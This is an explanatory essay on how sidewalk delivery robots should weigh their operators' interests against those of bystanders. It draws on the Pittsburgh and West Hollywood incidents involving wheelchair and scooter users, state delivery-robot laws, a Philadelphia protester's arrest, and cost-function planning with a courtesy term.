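# Whose interests a delivery or service robot should serve: its operator's or those of the people it passes

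## Who has a stake when a robot uses the sidewalk

A delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries food, groceries or parcels from a shop to a customer's door, mostly along sidewalks and crosswalks. Many US state laws call it a personal delivery device. It steers using cameras, other sensors and satellite positioning, and a remote human supervisor steps in when it gets stuck. The industry dates from 2014, when two co-founders of Skype, Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis, started Starship Technologies in Estonia. The pandemic then turned a small project into a large one, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*.

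The company that runs the robot and sets what it optimises is its operator. The robot acts on behalf of the operator and the customer who placed the order, who are called its principals. Bystanders are everyone else the robot affects. How far the robot should serve its principals when doing so harms or inconveniences bystanders is an ethical question, and also an engineering one because someone has to write an answer into the software. Two encounters between robots and disabled people, six years apart, illustrate the problem.

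### Pittsburgh, October 2019

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street that runs through the University of Pittsburgh. She was a doctoral student at the university and uses a power wheelchair. Starship's robots had begun to travel the campus without human handlers only days before, and one was standing on the far side of the street in the curb ramp, the slope that lets wheelchairs move between the street and the sidewalk.

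Ackerman gave her fullest account in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (2021), an interview study by Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues. She saw the robot from the street and assumed it would move before she arrived, but it stayed where it was, perhaps three inches from the edge of the ramp. The walk signal was about to end, and she could either go back across four lanes or try to mount the curb beside the ramp. She chose the curb, which gave her a painful jolt and might have left her stuck halfway up. In a 2019 essay for CityLab, she also wrote that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road.

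Ackerman described the episode on Twitter, and within two hours the university paused the tests. Starship's spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologised. He told The Pitt News that the robots should wait behind the ramp and that a mapping error at that one intersection had put this robot in the wrong place (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). By late Tuesday evening the company had watched the robot's video and issued a second statement without the apology. It said it was glad that Ackerman had been able to travel "past the robot without stopping", as Moss reported in *Food robot testing has resumed*. Tests restarted on Friday at noon under human supervision. Regular service began the following January, according to a Fast Company report that Axios quoted in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

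The two accounts are compatible. Ackerman did get past the robot. According to Pittsburgh City Paper, she says she never claimed otherwise, and she defended the word "trapped" as a description of how she had to change her path. A video of her passing shows that she reached the sidewalk, but it can't settle whether a wheelchair user should have to climb a curb in front of traffic to get there. Starship and Ackerman disagreed less about the facts than about what counts as a burden, and the same disagreement arises in every attempt to measure how robots affect the people around them.

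On the same day, Heather Tomko, a public health researcher at the university who also uses a wheelchair, met a robot in the middle of a sidewalk and could not pass it on either side. Alisa Grishman, who founded the advocacy group Access Mob Pittsburgh, said in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* (Martines, 2019) that a robot idling in a curb ramp had once held her up for three light cycles.

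### West Hollywood, September 2025

Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home from a medical procedure when he came up behind a robot operated by Serve Robotics, a California company. CBS News dated the encounter to September 13 in *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025), but Chaney said "Friday, Sept. 12" in an interview that Fox Business used for *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. September 12 was a Friday, so his date is more likely.

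Chaney tried to pass the robot on the right, and it moved right. He then tried the left, and it crossed the sidewalk in front of him and stopped suddenly. He was accelerating to get around it and ran into its back. He was not hurt, but he said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since and that he would have fallen if he had been on the crutches he uses for short distances. He also said the robot then backed into him. Serve denied this and said the robot had only stopped abruptly, according to Suggest, a gossip site relaying a statement to People magazine.

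The company was candid about the rest. In a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times article *Viral collision of delivery robot and man in mobility scooter sparks online firestorm*, Serve explained that a system "designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield right of way" had instead caused the robot to impede Chaney. A separate mechanism caused the full stop. The robot had sensed a pedestrian close by and entered what Serve calls its fail-safe state.

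Stopping is a sensible default for a robot that might otherwise run into someone. It helps much less when a person is already committed to passing, and not at all when a person needs the spot where the robot has stopped. The robot in Ackerman's case was motionless the whole time, so a count of robots hitting people would have left her out. Shortly after the Pittsburgh incident, Anat Caspi, who directs a centre for accessible technology at the University of Washington, drew this distinction in a FreightWaves interview, *Socializing the autonomous robot*. "We are pretty good at avoiding collisions," she said, but not very good at teaching robots to behave among people.

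Both complainants were harassed after speaking up. Strangers told Ackerman to come back when she was in the hospital, and she stopped feeling safe on her own campus. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, and he received death threats and accusations that he had staged the crash for money.

### What each party wants

Operators want robots that finish deliveries quickly and cheaply. When Serve's managers presented their results for the third quarter of 2026, they highlighted a 13% increase in robot speed, a delivery completion rate of 99.9% and large cuts in cost, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). All three figures measure the robot's own work, and a robot that waited longer for pedestrians would do worse on speed and probably on cost. An operator also has reasons to be considerate, since it depends on permits and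 public goodwill. Serve says that it designs its robots not to obstruct people, "in particular those with disabilities". Yet the robots need the same infrastructure as those people. In Serve Robotics' *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, an employee lists delivery robots among the beneficiaries of ramps built for wheelchair users, along with parents with strollers and travellers with luggage. All of them can use the same ramp as long as none of them blocks it.

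Merchants and delivery platforms want a cheaper courier. Bennett and colleagues say the robots are fifteen times cheaper than other delivery services, and even if that figure is several times too high, the savings would explain the interest. Serve has expanded its partnerships with the platforms DoorDash and Grubhub and launched software to bring in more merchants. But a restaurant may object when somebody else's robot gets in the way of its outdoor tables.

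Customers want their meals to arrive quickly and at a low price. During the pandemic, many also valued delivery without human contact. Not everyone can use the service, however. Tomko pointed out that the compartment of a Starship robot sits several feet below her range of reach, so she could not use a service that could block her way.

Cities have several interests, some of which conflict. Bennett and colleagues quote Bill Peduto, then mayor of Pittsburgh, on one of them, welcoming new technology: "You can either put up red tape or roll out the red carpet." His administration nevertheless made Starship meet an accessibility programme and a neighbourhood development group before it would issue a permit for the company's test of about 25 robots. The head of the city's transport department said it did this out of concern for wheelchair users and blind people. Within weeks, the robots were blocking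 ramps anyway. The director of the neighbourhood group told Martines that her organisation had hosted a public meeting and had no responsibility for the robots. This sort of consultation lets residents voice concerns but gives them no power to act on them.

Caspi thinks cities should ask companies to pay for using the walkways and to share the data their robots gather there, which cities need and often cannot afford to collect.

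Bystanders mostly want to use the sidewalk as they did before the robots came. Chaney told the Los Angeles Times that his only aim that day was to get where he was going "safely and unimpeded". Some people find the robots charming, and many commenters sided with the robot against him. But while customers accept terms of service, merchants sign contracts and cities issue permits, no pedestrian has agreed to anything, and many may not know whose robot it is. Ackerman argued in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* that neither a technology's users nor bystanders like her should have to carry the burden of change. Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, which would at least move some of that burden to the company.

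Couriers also have a stake, since robots may take their work. Their dispute is about labour, and even perfect behaviour by robots on the sidewalk would not resolve it.

### People who happen to be there

Researchers in human-robot interaction call people in Ackerman's and Chaney's position "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs. Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020), in the call for the workshop *The Forgotten in HRI*, defined them as people who do not deliberately seek an interaction with a robot but find themselves in its presence by coincidence. She and her co-organisers called the group "often-forgotten" and attributed this to the field's having done most of its work in laboratories, where everyone in a study has come to deal with the robot and passers-by are missing from the data. The organisers chose delivery robots in cities as the workshop's common example and asked, among other things,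 how designing for such people differs from designing for a user.

The definition depends on what a person intended and doesn't cover what happens next. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), who studied delivery robots on public streets, gloss the term as people who "happen to be there". That described Chaney only for a moment, before he had to contend with a machine for space on the sidewalk. "Bystander" is a plainer word, and it covers him both before and after that point.

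Research can also study bystanders without being concerned for their interests. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) takes up the InCoP concept and treats the people around an urban robot as possible helpers when its software cannot resolve a situation. This interest is understandable, since a food delivery robot once drove under police tape and through an active crime scene. But a pedestrian who frees a stuck robot spends time and effort on unpaid work for the operator, even if they do it gladly. Designers who read this research need to know whether it treats bystanders as people with claims or as a resource.

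### How a robot picks its path

A navigating robot starts with a route, but the harder task is moving through its immediate surroundings. Several times a second, its software locates the robot, detects nearby people and objects, and predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds. The software then generates short candidate paths and scores each with a formula called a cost function. The robot follows the path with the lowest score until the next update.

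A typical cost function adds up weighted terms for progress (how long the path takes), safety (how likely a collision is) and comfort (how closely the path passes people, or how suddenly it turns). Other requirements, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from people, are constraints, and the planner rejects any path that violates one, whatever its score.

An invented example shows how these choices can change what a robot does. A robot has to wait for a signal, and it can wait in the curb ramp or two metres behind it. Waiting in the ramp takes 30 seconds in all, and waiting behind it takes 32 because the robot starts its crossing from further back. Nobody is near when it pulls up, so the safety and comfort terms are zero for both. If each second adds one penalty point, the robot chooses the ramp, which has the lower score. If the engineers add a penalty for the chance that someone will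 need the ramp, say a 10% probability times the 40 seconds that the person would lose, the ramp's score rises by four points to 34 and the robot waits behind it. A constraint against standing in ramps would have ruled out the ramp whatever the scores. But a constraint works only if the software correctly identifies where it applies, and Starship's explanation of a mapping error suggests a failure of this type, in which the company had the right rule but the robot's map was wrong.

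Prediction also causes problems, because people react to the robot while it is reacting to them. Two pedestrians who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both to the other. Serve has said only that its system for predicting and yielding produced the opposite of yielding, but a loop like this would fit what Chaney described. The robot would predict that he was going left and clear that side just as he switched to the right. People usually break the loop with a glance or by standing aside, but Serve's robot stopped in front of him.

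Engineers do not have to set every weight by hand. With inverse reinforcement learning, they can record how people walk among one another and infer the cost function that would explain the behaviour. The robot then shows as much or as little regard for others as the recorded people did.

The robot's planner represents each party's interests differently. It represents the operator's and customer's interests as progress toward the destination, which is the reason the robot moves at all. A city can impose constraints, such as speed caps and closed zones. Bystanders' interests appear in the safety and comfort terms, but only to the extent that an engineer has anticipated the particular way a robot can obstruct them. For example, a standard penalty for passing too close to people would not have applied when the Pittsburgh robot rolled into an empty ramp.

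### The scale of deployment, and the question

When Ackerman encountered her robot, about 25 of them were being tested in her part of Pittsburgh. By 2026, Starship alone operated in more than 80 cities across North America, Europe and Asia, according to Engadget. Engadget also cites the research firm Transforma Insights, which estimates that there were 28,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide in 2025 and forecasts 559,000 by 2035. The forecast is a guess about a young market and may include vehicles other than sidewalk robots, but there is little doubt that the number is growing. Serve's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $2.8 million, but that was more than 300% higher than a year earlier, and the company was launching in Gold Coast, Australia.

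Individual cities still have fairly few delivery robots. Chicago has about 100, from Serve and its competitor Coco Robotics, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, posted on the site of the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The city added a category for robot complaints to its 311 line, and its pilot programme will end after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. More than 20 US states classify the robots as pedestrians, but some cities, including San Francisco and Toronto, have restricted or banned them.

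A growing number of people meet robots they did not order, and the rules differ from place to place. People disagree about how a robot should treat those who neither instructed it nor agreed to its presence. Some hold that it should serve its operator and customers as well as it can within the limits of law and safety. Others would give some weight to the burden on bystanders and have the robot give way whenever that weighted burden is larger than its own. A stricter view gives the people on the sidewalk priority, so that no gain in deliveries can justify making them worse off. Some critics think no software setting is enough, because the sidewalk belongs to the public, who must agree before the robots arrive.

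## The view that a robot serves its operator within the rules

The simplest answer treats a delivery robot as a tool of its operator, like a van. A company may use its van to deliver goods as quickly and cheaply as it can, without weighing each trip against the trouble it causes the people the van passes. The law protects those people through speed limits, safety standards, compulsory insurance and the right to sue if the van injures them. Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1970 that a business should pursue profit as long as it stays within the rules of the game. On this view, an operator owes bystanders what the law requires, and if they deserve more, legislators should change the law.

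The best argument for the view is that if a robot weighed people's interests for itself, someone working for the operator would almost certainly choose the weights. Pedestrians could not look them up, a court would struggle to tell whether the robot had applied them correctly, and a software update could change them overnight. By contrast, legislators debate a speed limit in public, anyone can read it, and a police officer can measure whether a robot has broken it. A speed limit also covers everyone equally, whereas a robot that judged each person's needs would have to guess from camera images who was disabled or in a hurry.

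Predictability matters as well, especially to people who can't move out of the way quickly. Someone who knows that every robot must stop for pedestrians can cross in front of one with some confidence. If the robot stops only when it calculates that the person's delay outweighs the customer's, the person has to guess whether it will stop.

But the comparison with a van leaves out the driver. Drivers wave people across and back up when they notice they're blocking a ramp, and traffic law has always depended on them to do many small things that no statute requires. A robot that did only what the law requires would be less considerate than most of the people it replaces. Remote supervisors could make up some of the difference, but they mostly step in when a robot gets stuck, and one that blocks a curb ramp while waiting for a signal isn't stuck.

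### The benefits operators claim

Bystanders might accept some inconvenience if they also benefited from the robots, and operators say they do benefit. According to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Coco, Serve, Starship and Robot.com all present their robots as a better size for food delivery than cars, which pollute and clog the streets. Clemens (2026), who writes for a think tank that favours faster deployment, lists lower costs and relief for overworked couriers as further benefits in *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots*. He cites a city in China's Shanxi province where robots deliver an average of 2,500 orders a day at half the cost of manual labour.

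The claim about traffic depends on what the robot replaces. If a customer's meal would otherwise have come by car, there is one fewer car on the street. If it would have come by bicycle, the robot only moves the delivery from the street to the sidewalk.

Coco makes the most direct claim to help bystanders. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. According to *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026), Coco's robots log the obstacles they meet, and its software sorts each one by type and sets how long it stays on the map. A toppled scooter might stay for six hours and construction work for a week. BlindSquare then speaks a warning when a user comes within about 10 metres of an obstacle. Users can report that an obstacle has gone, which also updates the map that Coco's robots use. The service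 is live in Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami and Jersey City, according to Next City.

Coco also says it used its routing data to identify three places in Venice, Los Angeles, where new curb ramps would open a whole neighbourhood to wheelchairs. The city built the ramps. Coco's robots needed them too, so in this case the company and wheelchair users had the same interest.

All this could be valuable, but so far the evidence comes from the companies. BlindSquare has had roughly 90,000 downloads across 190 countries in 14 years, so few of its users can live near a Coco robot. A blind pedestrian might also want to be warned about the robot itself. On the view that operators owe only what the law requires, Coco provides the data as a favour and is free to stop at any time.

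### One goal and a list of limits

An engineer can turn this view into a planner quite directly. For each candidate path p, let T(p) be the time the delivery would take. The robot then solves a constrained problem:

minimise T(p), subject to

- speed ≤ v_max at every moment
- distance to every person ≥ d_min at every moment
- wherever the robot's path would conflict with a pedestrian's, the pedestrian goes first

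Only the three limits protect bystanders. The robot must obey them no matter how much time it could save by breaking them, but once a path satisfies all three, the robot gives no weight to any further inconvenience to bystanders.

Suppose a robot reaches a narrow gap between a café's tables and a wall. Going through now takes 60 seconds, and going around takes 61. A man with a walker is coming the other way. He is far enough away that the robot's software predicts no conflict, but if the robot goes through, he will have to wait 20 seconds at the far end for it to come out. The planner sends the robot through to save one second, and would do the same if he had to wait two minutes. Everywhere inside the limits, the planner sets λ, the weight given to a bystander's losses relative to the robot's own, to zero.

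A great deal therefore depends on which limits the law supplies.

### What the state laws require

Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 is a good example because it is detailed and generous to operators. It took effect on January 30, 2021, and changed the definition of "pedestrian" in the state's Vehicle Code. *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), from the state transport department, PennDOT, reproduces the definition. The term now covers a person on foot, a person with a mobility disability in a wheelchair or similar device, and a personal delivery device. An empty robot may weigh up to 550 pounds.

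Defining a robot as a pedestrian mainly settles which traffic rules apply. The robot may use sidewalks, and drivers must yield to it in crosswalks. The duties fall on the company that holds the state's authorisation and on the people who operate the robots for it. According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a robot may be up to 32 inches wide, 42 inches long and 72 inches tall. For up to the first 180 days, an operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. After that, remote monitoring is enough.

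The operating rules, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, set a speed limit of 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas, about four times walking pace, and 25 on roadways. They set no minimum distance from people, so an operator can choose its own value for d_min. They require a robot to "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around" pedestrians and cyclists. PennDOT's guidance for applicants shortens this to a duty to yield, but under the full wording a robot can comply by steering around someone instead of giving way, even if the person has to slow down or wonder which side it will choose.

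An operator that breaks the rules faces a modest fine of between $25 and $1,000, according to Counsel Stack's *Criminal penalties*. The state may also revoke the operator's authorisation if a knowing and wilful violation leads to death, serious injury or property damage, or if the operator is unable to run its robots safely (FindLaw, *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8520. Enforcement*). Each operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance per incident, according to Counsel Stack's *Insurance and liability*.

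Arizona has the same insurance figure, and a lawsuit there may show how well liability works. According to a university police report, a Starship robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in 2023 and struck her several times. KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) reports that a jury may soon decide who is liable. Liability exists for cases like this, with an injury, a defendant and a police report, but someone held up for two minutes behind a robot has none of these and will not sue.

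Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017, giving them "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", as quoted in FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* Planetizen's *Are Robots Coming to a Sidewalk Near You?* (2021) counted 32 bills in 27 states over the next four years, and by the end of 2022 at least 23 states had some law on the subject, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Speed and weight limits vary widely. New Hampshire lets robots travel at 10 miles per hour but caps their weight at 80 pounds, while Georgia allowed 500 pounds at 4 miles per hour. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* described that state's law as arguably among the least restrictive outside Florida.

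### Disability law and safety standards

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination, only partly fills the gaps, because it places its clearest duties for sidewalks on governments. Title II covers state and local bodies, and a federal appeals court held in Barden v. Sacramento (2002) that it applies to a city's sidewalks. Cities must install curb ramps when they build or alter streets and must keep accessible features in working order.

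Title III chiefly covers private businesses that run places open to the public, such as restaurants, shops and hotels. A robot company doesn't run the sidewalk, and it is doubtful that its robot counts as a "place". A wheelchair user who finds a robot blocking a ramp may therefore have a better claim against the city that allowed the robots than against the company that operates them. Engadget is right to call a robot that obstructs the sidewalk only a "potential" violation.

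A robot of legal size can still block a wheelchair user on a sidewalk that is wide enough without it. Federal accessibility standards generally call for a clear path at least 36 inches wide. If a robot of the maximum width allowed in Pennsylvania stops at the edge of a five-foot sidewalk, it leaves 28 inches.

A city can bind the operator by contract instead. West Hollywood's current agreement with Serve and Coco includes penalties for ADA violations, which the earlier agreement lacked, according to Next City.

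Technical standards could also set limits. In 2014, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, which covers hazards such as collisions and falls involving personal care robots, including machines that fetch things around the home or help people walk. ISO later began revising it to cover service robots more broadly. ISO 4448 is more relevant because it covers robots in public areas, including sidewalks. Its first part came out in 2024 as a technical report, which describes a field without setting requirements. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. Pennsylvania wrote its own equipment rules. Those listed in OTMA's *PennDOT adds new Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) definition* concern brakes and lamps, and have little bearing on where a robot should wait.

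### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

In October 2026, a case in Philadelphia tested the rules against someone who wanted to block robots rather than get past them. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reported for CNN that Carolyn Marvin, 78, had made a habit of standing in front of the Avride robots that Uber Eats had introduced to the city in March. Marvin, a retired communications professor who taught a course on freedom of expression at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to the loss of couriers' jobs, the robots' cameras and the danger to pedestrians.

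On October 14, the retired Penn professor was on her way home from a flu shot when she saw a robot on Filbert Street and stepped into its path. Someone reported "criminal mischief involving a robot". Officers told her several times to move, and when she refused they arrested her and cited her for disorderly conduct (Hunt, 2026, *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*). She later told CNN, "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

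The arrest is weaker evidence about robots' rights than the headlines suggest. Act 106's penalty section doesn't make blocking a robot an offence, and its fines apply to operators and to people who run robots without authorisation. Police instead used Pennsylvania's general disorderly conduct law, which requires that a person intend to cause, or recklessly risk causing, public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm. Marvin says that she never blocks human pedestrians and that she delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes. A court would have to decide whether a delay of that length is a public inconvenience, and whether the First Amendment protects her protest anyway. She plans to contest the charge on First Amendment grounds.

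The robot's status as a pedestrian may not help the prosecution much either. That definition is in the Vehicle Code, while disorderly conduct is an offence under the state's criminal code. The same Act that makes the robot a pedestrian also requires it to yield to Marvin or go around her. It did neither successfully, because she moved when it moved. The law clearly bars the robot from pushing past a person in its way, but Act 106's operating rules don't cover how long a person may stay there on purpose.

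This case gives the view some support, because the robot kept to its limits and human officers dealt with the conflict under a law that courts can review. A robot that decided for itself whether Marvin's protest outweighed a customer's lunch would be much more troubling. Still, the police came because a person was delaying a robot, and it is hard to imagine them doing the same for a person delayed by a robot.

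Uber Eats lets customers decline delivery by robot, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026), but pedestrians have no such option. Cuffe's *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (2026) reported that, a week after the arrest, Philadelphia's robots were expanding to those two delivery services.

### When a robot obeys the rules and still blocks the ramp

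The hardest cases for this view are those where the robot causes a problem without exceeding any of its limits. A robot stopped on a curb ramp is under any speed limit, isn't approaching anyone, and has no path that could conflict with anyone else's. Its planner can record a perfect result while a wheelchair user waits in the road.

Act 106 came a year after the incident in Pittsburgh, and it is unclear whether its duty to yield would have required the robot to move. A wheelchair user could argue that a robot standing on a ramp denies the right of way to anyone who needs the ramp. The operator could answer that yielding means letting someone else go first, and that its robot was not moving.

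An earlier version of the bill would have left less room for this dispute. LegiScan's *Pennsylvania 2019 SB1199 Amended* contains a duty to "yield or clear the right-of-way" and a separate duty to refrain from "unreasonably interfering with traffic, including pedestrians". The first duty would require a robot to move off the ramp. The operating rules that became law contain neither phrase.

The natural reply is that Pennsylvania should put them back. The New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* forbids robots to "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians", and a bill that the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) received in February uses nearly the same words. Legislators can also respond to particular failures. For example, Tennessee now bars robots from crosswalks unless their software can identify a crosswalk and use it safely, according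 to LegiList's *SB 1625*. On this view, blocked ramps show that the rules are new, and new traffic rules shouldn't be expected to be complete.

The reply holds for curb ramps, because a rule against stopping on them is easy to write and check as long as the robot's map is right. A broader duty is harder to turn into a limit. David Rodriguez, a co-founder of Robot.com, told Next City that robots should stay off any sidewalk too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair. The principle is admirable, but he declined to name a minimum width, which a planner needs.

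The phrase "unreasonably interfere" poses the same problem on a larger scale. Its great merit is that it covers cases that no legislator foresaw and that precise rules would miss. But to follow it, a robot must estimate how much it is interfering and how much interference would be reasonable, given its reason for being there. It must therefore compare the burden on a bystander with the burden on the operator, and defenders of this view wanted to keep that judgment out of the software.

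A defender might say that drivers live with vague duties such as reasonable care, and that courts settle the details afterwards. Companies would then set cautious limits to stay out of trouble. This works tolerably well for crashes, but it would work less well for delays, because few people would go to court over a delay.

### Operators at the drafting table

The case for public rules depends on the public having made them, but operators have had a large part in making them. Starship helped draft the first four state laws, in Virginia, Idaho, Wisconsin and Florida. According to Quartz, the weight limits in those laws suited Starship's robots, which weighed about 45 pounds, but excluded those of a competitor, Marble, which weighed more than 80. Starship denied trying to keep rivals out.

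Amazon and FedEx came next, with larger robots, though FedEx has since cancelled its own. In 2020 the two companies "seeded and backed" similar bills in more than a dozen states, and at least six became law that year, according to a Wired article reposted by the Teamsters, a union that opposes such bills, as *Amazon and FedEx Push to Put Delivery Robots on Your Sidewalk* (2020). The bills' speed and weight limits differed from state to state. In Kansas, lawmakers and lobbyists said that Amazon had helped draft a bill that would have allowed robots on any sidewalk in the state and barred cities from making their own rules. Carl Hansen, who runs government relations at Coco, told Smart Cities Dive that differences between state laws often depend on which operator led the campaign for the bill.

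Companies can legitimately explain their products to legislatures, and they did not always win. The Kansas bill failed, and the state's governor vetoed another in 2022 because it left open questions about liability and enforcement. In North Carolina, a league of municipalities objected to a ban on local rules and won local officials the power to prohibit the robots. But the league had staff and lobbyists, and it was defending the powers of cities. People who use wheelchairs had less success in Pennsylvania, where accessibility advocates and the Teamsters opposed Act 106 and lost.

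Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies new technology, said in the Wired article that well-placed companies saw a chance to shape the law "before everyone starts talking about it". Timing matters because people usually discover what a robot can block only after robots arrive. Later revisions can correct early mistakes, but they won't necessarily favour pedestrians. In 2026 Georgia's legislature passed a bill to raise the robots' speed limit from four miles per hour to seven, according to Clemens.

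The argument that the rules represent the public is weaker when the operator helped write them. On this view, legislators should decide how much a bystander's time matters because a company's engineers have no authority to do so. But if the company's lobbyists propose the limits and its engineers then disregard any inconvenience to bystanders within them, the company is making much of that decision itself.

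## The view that a robot should weigh bystanders' costs against its own

The planner in the café example saved one second on the delivery by making a man with a walker wait 20 seconds. A planner that also counted his time would have sent the robot around him.

On this view, a robot should give a loss the same weight whoever bears it. Twenty seconds of a pedestrian's time matter as much as twenty seconds of a customer's, because ordering a meal doesn't make a person's time more valuable. The robot should therefore give way when that would spare someone a large loss and barely affect its delivery, and carry on when the person would lose almost nothing and the delivery would suffer badly. Utilitarians hold this view because they think everyone's interests count equally. Economists have a different reason, which is that a company will do too much harm to outsiders if it doesn't have to pay for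 it. A robot that takes that harm into account behaves as though its operator had to pay.

A robot that weighs bystanders' burdens against its own can also handle situations that no legislator listed in advance. It makes the comparison that New Hampshire's rule against unreasonable interference requires. People have some reason to accept the result, because many of them are customers on some days and pedestrians on others. If robots keep the total burden low, most people should benefit overall across a year, even if a few encounters go against them. That argument fails for anyone who is often in a robot's way and can't use the service. Tomko, who could not reach into Starship's compartment, would have been inconvenienced without benefiting.

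Robots on real streets often seem not to weigh bystanders' inconvenience against their own. During the fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), researchers watched pedestrians step aside, slow down or change direction while delivery robots kept to their course. They call the expectation that people will yield "robot privilege". One robot honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in a phone, though it was evidently able to go around obstacles, because it made a silent detour around a barking dog.

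### The courtesy term

The standard formula for this kind of weighing comes from research on self-driving cars. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that cars were becoming more aggressive as their planners improved. Older planners guessed where other drivers were going and stayed out of their way. Newer ones also predicted how drivers would react to the car itself, and a planner that can count on people to brake can cut in front of them. Sun and colleagues' remedy was to add a term to the cost function for the inconvenience the car causes:

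total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, C − B)

Here C is the other person's cost if the robot follows a given plan, and B is that person's cost in a baseline situation chosen for comparison. The weight λ is zero for a robot that only follows the rules, but the designer can set it as high as they like.

To use the formula, the robot needs a model of what the other person wants, such as keeping up speed without braking hard. For every plan it considers, it predicts the person's best response and calculates the cost of that response to them. It subtracts the baseline cost, multiplies any excess by λ and adds its own cost. In the simulations, each plan covered one second, divided into ten steps.

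Subtracting the baseline is meant to remove costs that the robot didn't cause, such as a driver's wait at a red light. Because of the "max(0, …)", the robot is penalized for leaving someone worse off than in the baseline but not rewarded for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues took this asymmetry from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

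### Three baselines

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines. In the first, B is the cost the person would have had if the robot had not been on the road. In the second, B is the lowest cost the person could have had if the robot had done everything possible to help them, including holding up other traffic. In the third, B is the lowest cost the person could have managed while the robot kept doing what it was already doing, such as driving at a constant speed. They introduced the third baseline out of fairness to the car's own passengers, whose needs also matter.

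In the simplest simulations, the choice made no difference. As λ rose, a car changing lanes left a larger gap in front of a human driver, until the driver no longer had to brake. When the driver started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. A courteous car turning left waited in the middle of the intersection for an oncoming driver, while a selfish one turned immediately and forced the driver to brake.

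The baselines led to different behavior when a human driver wanted to turn right while the robot car approached from the left, going straight. Compared with an absent robot or one that acted only to help the driver, making the driver wait was a large inconvenience, so the robot slowed down and let the driver go. If the baseline was a robot that carried on, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the courtesy term stayed at zero and the robot went first.

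This result is reasonable on a road, where someone turning in normally has to wait for the traffic already there. The baseline happened to match the rules about who has priority, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and on a sidewalk the baseline and the rules can differ.

### A robot on a curb ramp

In an invented example, a robot is waiting on a curb ramp when a wheelchair user needs to get up it. The robot would lose 8 units by moving. She would lose 20 if it stayed and nothing if it moved.

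| Baseline | Her cost in the baseline | Score if it stays | Score if it moves | It moves when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0 | 20λ | 8 | λ is above 0.4 |
| Robot wholly helpful | 0 | 20λ | 8 | λ is above 0.4 |
| Robot carrying on as before | 20 | 0 | 8 | never |

In the last row, the wheelchair user's baseline cost is already 20, because a robot that carried on as before would keep blocking the ramp. Staying leaves her no worse off than this baseline, so the courtesy term is zero. If the robot moved, she would be 20 units better off, but the formula doesn't count improvements, and the robot would still incur its own cost of 8. It therefore stays however large λ is, so an operator could truthfully advertise a very high courtesy weight for a robot that blocks the ramp.

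The choice of baseline for measuring a bystander's costs implies a judgment about who was entitled to the space. If the baseline is a ramp with no robot on it, the ramp was the bystander's to use, and whatever the robot takes from her counts as a loss. If the baseline is a robot that carries on, the ramp belongs to whoever got there first, and the robot does her a favour by moving off. An engineer might well settle this ethical question by accident, picking the second baseline because it is easy to compute from the robot's current motion alone.

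The asymmetry in the formula contributes as much to the problem as the baseline does. B is the same for every plan, so subtracting it lowers every plan's score equally and can't change their order. Only the rule against credit for improvements can change the order. Without that rule, moving would score 8 − 20λ in the last row of the table, staying would still score zero, and the robot would move at any λ above 0.4, as it does under the other baselines. But a robot that earned credit for every improvement would also have a reason to stop and help people it had not inconvenienced, perhaps by holding up traffic for them. Keeping the rule and using the absent robot as the baseline is more modest, since it would require the robot to leave people about as well off as if it had never come.

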